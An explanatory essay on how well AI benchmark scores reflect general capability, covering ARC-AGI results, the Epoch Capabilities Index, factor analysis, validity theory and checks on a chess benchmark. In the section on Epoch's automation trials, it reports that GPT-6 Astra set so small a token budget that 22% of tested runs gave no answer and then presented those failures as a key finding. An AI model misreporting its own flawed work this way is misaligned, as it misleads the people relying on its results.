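The two earlier benchmarks in the series consist of puzzles with no moves to make. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps. People spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

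By the autumn of 2026, models had caught up on both, and ARC Prize's *Results* shows how little those scores revealed about ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |

Of the models released that autumn, only Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-2 and below 6% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched it on ARC-AGI-1 and scored only 2.2 points higher on ARC-AGI-2, but 70 points higher on ARC-AGI-3.

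One explanation is that the games require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring and choosing a goal. Another is that developers had trained models on the older kind of puzzle. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that the benchmark's numbers stand for, although its prompt hadn't given them. The foundation thinks a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so that even a hidden puzzle would resemble the training data.

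The harness is a third possibility. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and a large part of the reason was that it lost its earlier reasoning during ARC-AGI-3 games. This can't happen on ARC-AGI-2, where a model answers each puzzle in one go. The results list doesn't show which harness each model used, so lost memory may also explain some of the gap between Inkling and Sonnet. Running both models through both harnesses would show how much. Until then, Inkling's 2.55% is good evidence that it plays badly under that test's conditions, but much weaker evidence that it can't learn a new game.

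The older tests no longer separate the highest-scoring models. Ten entries in the list scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but the seven of them that also have an ARC-AGI-3 score range from 35% to 100% on that test.

ARC-AGI-3 is now in the same position. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and GPT-6 scored 99.95%. Failing the last level of a single six-level game lowers the overall score by about half a point, so the gap between the two models is smaller than two such failures would produce. The foundation runs each test once, and Astra did slightly better on high effort than on maximum, so differences of this size may well be due to luck.

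### What eight months of progress shows

Differences in harness can't fully account for the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Under the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September, on games the foundation had never published and without outside tools.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra on maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even once they could finish the games. It observes that leading models now tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person does.

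AlphaZero, which played 44 million practice games, never showed this kind of learning. But the count of actions starts with the first move, so it leaves out everything a model learned about puzzle games in training. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts such comparisons with people as useful evidence about behaviour but argues that a model could match human efficiency without forming the same ideas about the game.

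Some of the progress may also be specific to this type of game. Developers knew the format from March and could have made similar games to train on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

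Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Kamradt is right that one game is weak evidence. The smaller gain across all of Witness is harder to dismiss, although Ning agrees that Opus 5 did improve there.

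OpenAI presented GPT-6 as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence. The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but would not make that claim. Its games are small, always respond to the same action in the same way, and have a definite end, which is true of few jobs. The foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

GPT-6 Astra's results on broader tests were more mixed. According to TNW, it scored 61 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, the same score as the model it replaced. Astra invented fewer facts and did better on long office tasks, but it got worse at scientific programming and at questions about long documents. A model can therefore gain 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 while its average on a range of other tests stays the same.

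## Do scores on different benchmarks reflect one general capability?

GPT-6 Astra's flat average stands out because scores on different benchmarks have mostly risen together over the years. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which compares the orders in which two benchmarks place the models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method give the last two figures the other way round, but they are close in either case.)

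The correlation between scores on different benchmarks is the best reason to take the scores seriously. If each score came mostly from memorised answers and quirks of the test, a model's rank in coding would be a poor guide to its rank in mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adds that many flawed tests of the same ability should together give a better estimate than any one of them, because their errors average out. But averaging can't remove errors that all the scores share, and a developer whose training data contain the answers to one popular benchmark probably has the answers to others too.

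### How factor analysis works

People's scores on different tests are also correlated, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explained this. His work led to factor analysis, a way to find how few unobserved quantities, or factors, could account for the correlations between many tests.

Suppose that across a group of models, mathematics scores correlate 0.72 with coding scores and 0.63 with science scores, and coding scores correlate 0.56 with science scores. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor that the tests share. If a single factor is the only thing the three tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for science fit all three correlations, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of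 a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which here is 81% for mathematics but only 49% for science.

Three tests are too few to check whether one factor explains the correlations, because some set of three loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. With a fourth test, the one-factor explanation can fail. If the new test correlates 0.54 with mathematics, its loading has to be 0.6, and it should correlate 0.48 with coding. If it correlates 0.75 with coding instead, the new test and coding must have something else in common, and the analyst needs a second factor.

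A general factor of this kind summarises how members of a group differ from each other. It doesn't show that a single mechanism within each member produces all its scores.

Principal component analysis, a similar method, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the sum of their standardised scores accounts for 90% of the variance and the difference between them accounts for the other 10%. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for half.

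### What remains after the first component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance. All its weights are positive, and the main benchmarks have similar weights, from 0.30 for GPQA to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that scores high on this component therefore does well on nearly every benchmark.

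Epoch compared the other components with components from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or running a factory in the game Factorio, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

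If the benchmarks were unrelated, no single component would explain close to half the variance. The other half could come from random error or from abilities that matter for only one benchmark, and this method can't distinguish the two because both look like noise. The estimate of one half may also be too high. Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimated each missing score from five similar cases, which could make the scores look more consistent than they are.

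Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found only a general factor. It argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. A set with few tests of some ability can't show whether that ability is separate from the rest. Psychologists took decades to assemble a suitable set for people, and AI systems may need a different one.

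### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

Epoch calculates the index itself with a formula much like Elo's. Epoch AI compares a model to a chess player with a rating and a benchmark to a chess puzzle with a rating of its own. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Elo's formula is the same one with the slope fixed at about 0.0058.

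The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, which both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Model at 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model's index score has to rise by about 13 points for its ARC-AGI score to go from 20% to 80%, and by about 35 points for the same gain on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with index scores close to 145, while WeirdML still separates models with scores much further from 145.

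The formula also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Take two invented benchmarks, an old one and a new one, both with a slope of 0.2:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | not taken | 140 |
| Model Y | 95% | 27% | 145 |
| Model Z | not taken | 50% | 150 |

The natural logarithm of a model's odds of success equals α(C − D) in the formula. For Model Y, this is about 3 on the old benchmark and −1 on the new one. Dividing the difference of 4 by the slope of 0.2 shows that the new benchmark is 20 points harder. If the old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, the new one has a difficulty of 150. Model X's score then puts its capability 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty, at 140, and Model Z's score puts its capability level with the new benchmark's difficulty, at 150. Models X and Z can be compared even though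 they have no test in common, because Model Y took both tests.

Real scores are noisy and nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch calculates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes the average with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value, because scores close to 0 or 100% give little information about its capability.

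The evidence for a general capability is how well the index reproduces the separate benchmark scores. The median rank correlation between the index and a benchmark is 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each benchmark helped to determine the index. The existence of the index is not evidence, because the formula assigns each model a single capability number and would do so even if skill at mathematics were unrelated to skill at coding.

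A single number can also hide differences that matter to users. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on versions of the index that use only one kind of benchmark:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra's 170 means its mathematics scores are what Epoch would expect from a model with an overall index of 170. Someone choosing a model for programming would do better to ignore the overall ranking in this case.

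### Why scores rise together

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want all of the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

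Testing models on a new kind of task that no developer had prepared for would show the difference. In a deep world, the next generation of models should be better at it anyway, while in a contingent world, models would improve only once somebody trained them for it.

AI has at times looked like each of these. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, could only play Go. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Epoch counts the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make less sense if improvement in one area readily carried over to the others. But this spending isn't decisive evidence,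 since material bought for one industry might help with other tasks too.

Epoch suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, to see whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data. Chess may come close to such a test, and several models' chess ratings depart from the general trend, but some developers may have trained their models for it.

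Training for popular benchmarks could also strengthen the general factor. If a developer prepares a model for twenty well-known tests, all twenty scores will rise together, and so will any index that combines them. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can inflate a model's index. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their index scores show.

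### Models of one season

Differences in release date can also make benchmark scores correlate. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds, shoe size barely predicts vocabulary. Newer models likewise tend to be larger and better trained, which may be why chess ratings broadly rose with the index.

Suppose developers release four models a year, and each model takes a mathematics test and a coding test. Each cell below gives the two scores in that order:

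| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20, 20 | 20, 30 | 30, 20 | 30, 30 |
| 2025 | 50, 50 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 | 60, 60 |
| 2026 | 80, 80 | 80, 90 | 90, 80 | 90, 90 |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between the tests is 0.96, and the first principal component accounts for 98% of the variance. Within each year, however, the correlation is zero. In 2026, two models scored 90 in mathematics and two scored 80. In each pair, one model scored 90 in coding and the other scored 80. A customer choosing among the 2026 models therefore can't use the mathematics scores to predict which ones are better at coding.

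A weak correlation within one season doesn't rule out a general ability, though. Models released in the same season differ little in general ability, so test-specific differences matter more. If general ability had a standard deviation of 3 points among those models, and the test-specific part of each score had a standard deviation of 5, the correlation within the season would be 9/(9 + 25), or about 0.26. Across all three years it would still be about 0.96. A handful of models from one season would be too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.26 from zero.

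Epoch warns about this effect in its correlations. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from the others. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. The median correlation of 0.73 is good evidence that benchmarks rank different generations of models similarly, but much weaker evidence that they do so for models released a few weeks apart.

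### Separating capability from size

In a thesis, Kearns tried to remove the effect of model size, using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public list of test scores for open models. The tests were tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that had been difficult for earlier language models. Kearns compared three ways of explaining the scores.

Psychologists use factor models to explain test scores by unobserved capabilities. These models take no account of size because they were designed for people, whereas one language model can have ten times as many parameters as another. Kearns argues that when researchers apply such a factor model to language models, its dominant factor is largely a proxy for the number of parameters.

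Computer scientists start from scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. A later variant, observational scaling laws, uses principal components of existing benchmark scores to predict performance on a new task. Kearns objects that the main component still mostly reflects size, and that the method counts measurement error as capability, so it fits the original benchmarks too closely and predicts others less well.

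Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, combines the two. A model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores, and each score includes some measurement error. The proposal can therefore explain why large models do better on everything without assuming a general factor.

The structured model beat the factor models on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than the scaling-law models did. Those tests were other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so this is good evidence that the method can predict scores on similar new tasks, but not on a very different benchmark. Outsiders also can't easily apply the method to the leading commercial models, because developers don't publish the sizes of those models.

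Kearns's result changes the explanation of the general factor more than its practical use. If larger models are better at nearly everything, a customer choosing between a small model and one ten times its size can rely on that trend, whatever its cause. For two models of about the same size, the result suggests that scores for separate capabilities would be more informative than one overall score.

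### What a point on the index means

Epoch calls its scale linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This follows from its formula, in which a 10-point rise on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 multiplies the odds of success by e², or about 7.4, whatever the starting score. Treating these rises as equal gains in capability is a choice about how to measure, and benchmark scores can't prove it right or wrong. Another formula might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in the same order, but space them differently.

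The choice of measure affects whether a graph of AI progress bends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid acceleration among its uses. It also mentions the hypothesis that AI will speed up AI research, which would make such acceleration important. Imagine three models, released a year apart, with index values of 130, 140 and 150. On a graph of the index, they lie on a straight line. Another measure, METR's time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, if the first model's horizon was 10 minutes, the second's would be 40 and the third's 160. The gain was 30 minutes in the first year and 120 in the second, so an equally accurate graph in minutes bends sharply upwards.

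If the index starts rising faster, the cause could be faster progress, the formula or a change in the benchmarks it includes. The evidence for faster progress would be stronger if a measure with a natural unit, such as hours of work or cost per task, also started improving faster at the same time.

Small differences between models are also hard to interpret because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, which can change a model's score even if it hasn't taken any new tests. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's comparison to 169 in November. Other models' scores may have risen too, but the increase was larger than Astra's original lead over Fable 5.1.

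### Forecasts about an average task and a particular one

A general factor helps forecast a model's average performance over many new tasks, but it predicts performance on any single task much less well, as rough arithmetic shows. Suppose the factor accounts for half the variance in scores on every task, in line with Epoch's analysis, and the rest is specific to each model and task. With the factor and scores measured in standard deviations, each task's loading on the factor is √0.5, or about 0.71.

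If two models from the same season differ by 0.2 on the general factor, the better one should lead by 0.2 × 0.71, or about 0.14, on a typical task. But the specific parts of the two scores each have a variance of 0.5, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1. If these parts follow a bell curve, the better model has about a 44% chance of scoring lower on any particular task. When scores are averaged over 100 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, and the better model's chance of scoring lower falls to about 8%.

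If the models differ by 2 standard deviations, as models released several years apart might, the better one has about an 8% chance of doing worse on a single task. A large gap on the index therefore helps predict which model will do better on a particular task, but a small gap barely helps.

GDPx tests professional work with 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. A company that does a bit of everything could reasonably choose a model by its average score, but that score would be a poor guide for a software company.

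The forecast also applies only to new tasks that resemble the ones used to derive the factor. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can grade, but much paid work can't be graded that way.

### Do scores predict real work?

Psychologists say a test has criterion validity to the degree that its scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test. A school exam has it if pupils with better marks later do better in their jobs. Programming is a good field for checking the criterion validity of AI benchmarks, because many coding benchmarks count a change as correct if it passes hidden tests, while a project's maintainers also care whether the code is clear and fits in with the rest.

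FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure whether models can solve difficult problems while meeting the standards of production code. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's figures for the hardest part of the test, which can be set beside Epoch AI's index values from August 2026:

| | Epoch index | Interval | FrontierCode, hardest part |
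|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4 to 165.9 | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 154.6 to 165.9 | 13.4% |

The model with the highest index also scored highest on FrontierCode. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same index, and Opus 4.8 scored more than twice as high on FrontierCode. Anthropic reported these results and makes two of the three models, so an independent test would be more reliable.

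FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses automatic tests, even when it couldn't look up existing fixes, but only 13.4% on FrontierCode. The FrontierCode tasks are also harder, so this drop doesn't measure the difference between automatic grading and a maintainer's judgement. Isolating that difference would require grading the same solutions both ways.

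Realistic tasks don't guarantee that a benchmark will forecast automation well either, as Epoch AI argues using the example of OpenAI's GDPval. Hundreds of experts helped build GDPval from tasks in many occupations, and it seemed the benchmark most likely to give early warning of automation. Models reached the human level on it soon after its release, but when Epoch researcher Anson Ho then tried to hand over his own work to AI, the AI failed every task.

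Epoch later extended this to a larger set of its regular work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), its staff judged six models by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. They also had the two highest index values at the time. If the index were unrelated to this work, there would be a 1 in 15 chance of the same two models ranking highest on both, so this is modest evidence that the index predicts which models are more useful.

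The share of requirements that models meet is a poor guide to whether their work is good enough. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Meeting 65% of the requirements also doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they miss may be the hardest.

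Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard. Both rounds cover a single organisation whose staff wrote the requirements and judged the results, so they can't show how models would do at a hospital or a law firm.

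The October average also excludes making a basic chart, a task Hong and colleagues had removed because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Its staff could do so without waiting for the average to reach 100% because they had checked the model's work on that task.

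## How can evaluators check that a benchmark measures what it claims to?

Epoch's staff could see whether a model had made a good chart, but nobody can observe reasoning or planning directly. The makers of a reasoning benchmark therefore need indirect evidence that it measures reasoning, and psychologists have been developing ways to get such evidence since at least the 1950s.

### Kinds of validity

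The puzzles in the invented Errands benchmark look like a test of planning, a quality psychologists call face validity. Face validity is weak evidence on its own, and four other kinds of evidence matter more.

A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Errands lacks content validity as a test of planning if sorting the shops by closing time solves every puzzle, because planning also involves dealing with conflicting constraints.

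Convergent validity means that a benchmark's scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability or a closely related one. Models that do well on Errands should also do well at timetabling classes. Discriminant validity means that the benchmark's scores don't track scores on tests of different abilities. If Errands scores tracked skill at copying numbers more closely than skill at timetabling, Errands would mostly be a copying test.

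Errands would have criterion validity if its scores predicted performance on real tasks, such as whether a shop's parcels arrive on time when a model plans the delivery routes.

Discriminant validity is especially hard to check in AI, because newer models do better on almost everything. Imagine two planning tests whose scores correlate 0.82 with each other, and a general-knowledge quiz that correlates 0.64 with each of them. Planning seems to have a lot to do with general knowledge. But all three tests also correlate 0.8 with the models' release dates. The partial correlation is what remains between tests A and B after allowing for date D:

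(r_AB − r_AD × r_BD) / √((1 − r_AD²)(1 − r_BD²))

For the two planning tests this is (0.82 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.5. For a planning test and the quiz it is (0.64 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0. The planning tests therefore share something with each other, besides the general progress of AI, that they don't share with the quiz. An evaluator who looked only at the original correlations would have missed this.

### Three theories of validity

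Psychologists disagree about what this evidence is supposed to establish. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts and asks which one suits language models.

Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity, from 2004, is the most demanding. Under it, a test of reasoning is valid only if the test-taker really has reasoning and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict, because it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the insides of models might one day find the parts responsible for reasoning, but so far they have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge.

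Under the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. GPQA is therefore neither valid nor invalid in itself. A score of 87% might be good evidence that a model knows a lot of science but poor evidence that it can write a research paper. Freiesleben objects that this account gives researchers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. The account also makes validity depend on so many things, including the ethical consequences of using the test, that it is hard to say where validity is established.

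Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. Before building a test, researchers write down a nomological network, a web of the relations they expect between the ability they want to measure and other things they can test. These relations define the ability. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human abilities with three levels: narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. In this example, the network predicts that good reasoners will have good working memory and that reasoning will be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

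Researchers then build and check a separate benchmark for each narrow task. Two independent benchmarks of number sequences, for instance, should rank models similarly. Researchers take a weighted average of the task scores as the reasoning score and check whether its correlations match those the network predicts.

Test results sometimes won't match the network of expected relations between abilities. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The tests may be bad, or reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because the design of AI benchmarks is still immature. That is sensible at first, but if researchers always blamed the tests, no result could count against the network. They would need to say in advance which results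 would make them change it.

Freiesleben applies a theory of human abilities to software because people who hear that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense and expect the abilities that go with it in people. This is a good argument about what developers should be able to show before they make such claims. It's less convincing as a guide to how models work, and Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may turn out to differ from the human one.

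Flaws that many tests share are a more serious problem for this account. If the same shortcut solved every planning benchmark, the scores would correlate as the network predicts, even if no model could plan. Borsboom had complained that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a real ability causes the scores, the predicted correlations should appear. If they don't, that is evidence against the benchmark, but a shared shortcut could also produce them. To rule out a shortcut, evaluators have to change the items or look at how the models got their answers, which means asking what causes the scores, as Borsboom did.

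### What benchmark makers do in practice

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues shows that common practice is far from any of these theories. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

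| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Reused data from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
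| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts that experts define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most experts would accept.

These percentages are not very precise. Two reviewers independently answered the questions for 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, including some of the best known. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The review is still strong evidence that most makers skip checks they could have done, because the gaps are far too big for disagreements between reviewers to explain.

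Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse models' errors, and justify their claim that the benchmark is valid.

Bean and colleagues applied these checks to GSM8K and concluded that it is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Its makers wrote new problems and had people check them. But a model can reason correctly on a word problem and then make an arithmetic mistake, so Bean and colleagues would let it answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and have the grader calculate the result. They would also hold back some problems and add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove the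 test from their training data. They want more explanation wherever people use GSM8K to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

### Eleven checks

The table below lists these recommendations, along with methods that have exposed faults in other benchmarks, in roughly the order evaluators would use them.

| Check | What it can detect | What would count against the benchmark | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
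| Define the ability and sample tasks from it | Missing or lopsided coverage | Important kinds of task are absent | Experts' time |
| Run trivial baselines | Shortcuts and faulty scoring | A program without the ability scores well | Very little |
| Write fresh and altered items | Memorised answers and narrow tricks | Scores drop on items that are no harder | Writing items and matching their difficulty |
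| Test easier tasks that the ability should cover | Gaps that hard items hide | Models pass the hard items and fail the easy ones | Little, if the tasks have clear answers |
| Score moves or steps as well as outcomes | Luck and unsound methods | Right answers often follow wrong steps | An answer key for every step |
| Vary the harness and budget | Failures that the set-up causes | Minor changes reorder the models | Many more runs |
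| Measure people under the same conditions | Faulty items and misjudged difficulty | People who have the ability do badly | Recruiting and paying people |
| Read transcripts | Wrong answer keys, format errors and cheating | Most failures have nothing to do with the ability | Skilled readers |
| Report uncertainty | Differences due to chance | The error is larger than the gaps between models | More items |
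| Keep some items private | Training on the test | Scores are much higher on public items | Outsiders can't inspect the items |
| Seek an outside audit | Faults that the makers missed or had reason to ignore | Auditors find many broken items or can't reproduce scores | Fees and access |

A chess benchmark from Epoch AI is a good example for trying these checks, because Epoch has published how it made the test, how people did on it and what an auditor found wrong with it.

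### What the chess puzzles cover

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether a model can find the best move in 100 chess positions, each given as a line of text in standard notation. A program made the positions by simulating games. It played the first six moves for each side at random, then let the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searched the game for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The program discarded positions where that move simply took an undefended piece, or took a piece with a less valuable one, since those moves are usually obvious.

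This recipe includes only positions with one best move, so it leaves out the many moments in a game when several moves are about equally good and a player has to choose a plan. It also includes only moves that at least one simulated player missed, so a model's score will probably be lower than the share of best moves it finds in ordinary games. Both restrictions are acceptable in a test of finding difficult moves but would be faults in a test of overall chess ability. The champion measure would need whole games, and the expert measure would need all kinds of positions.

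Trivial baselines are easy to devise for chess puzzles. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a program that picks one at random would solve about 3 puzzles out of 100. A rule such as "take the most valuable piece you can" might do better, though Epoch's filter removed the positions where it would help most. KinGPT, the small model that learned only from chess positions and their best moves, would be a more revealing baseline. If it scored as well as the leading language models, a high score would clearly not require general reasoning.

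Baselines can also expose faulty scoring. Epoch AI found that some models scored below random guessing on multiple-choice tests because they hadn't written their answers in the required form. If a model scores 15% on science questions with four options, where guessing would average 25%, the score mainly reflects its failure to follow the format rather than its knowledge of science.

### New positions and easier questions

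New chess puzzles are easy to generate. Epoch's program found about one usable position in every five simulated games, so 100 more would take about 500 games. A new set made the same way should be about as hard as the original, so a lower score on the new set would suggest that a model had seen the original puzzles.

The drop would have to be large, though. If a model scored 40% on the original 100 puzzles, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. With 100 new puzzles, a drop of less than about 13 points could easily be chance. Even thousands of new puzzles would only lower that threshold to about 10 points, because the original set would still be small.

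Altered chess positions avoid part of this problem. An evaluator can swap the colours and mirror the board from top to bottom, so that Black faces the position White had. The best move is then the mirror image of the original, and the position is exactly as hard as before. A model that solved many puzzles only in their original form would be relying on something other than the position. Most benchmarks have no such exact transformation, so the GSM1k researchers had to time people on both sets of problems to compare their difficulty.

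An evaluator could also ask easier questions about the same positions, such as whether the king is in check or which pieces attack a given square. A person needs most of this knowledge to find a brilliant move. If a model found the move but got the easy questions wrong, it would be hard to say that it understood the position.

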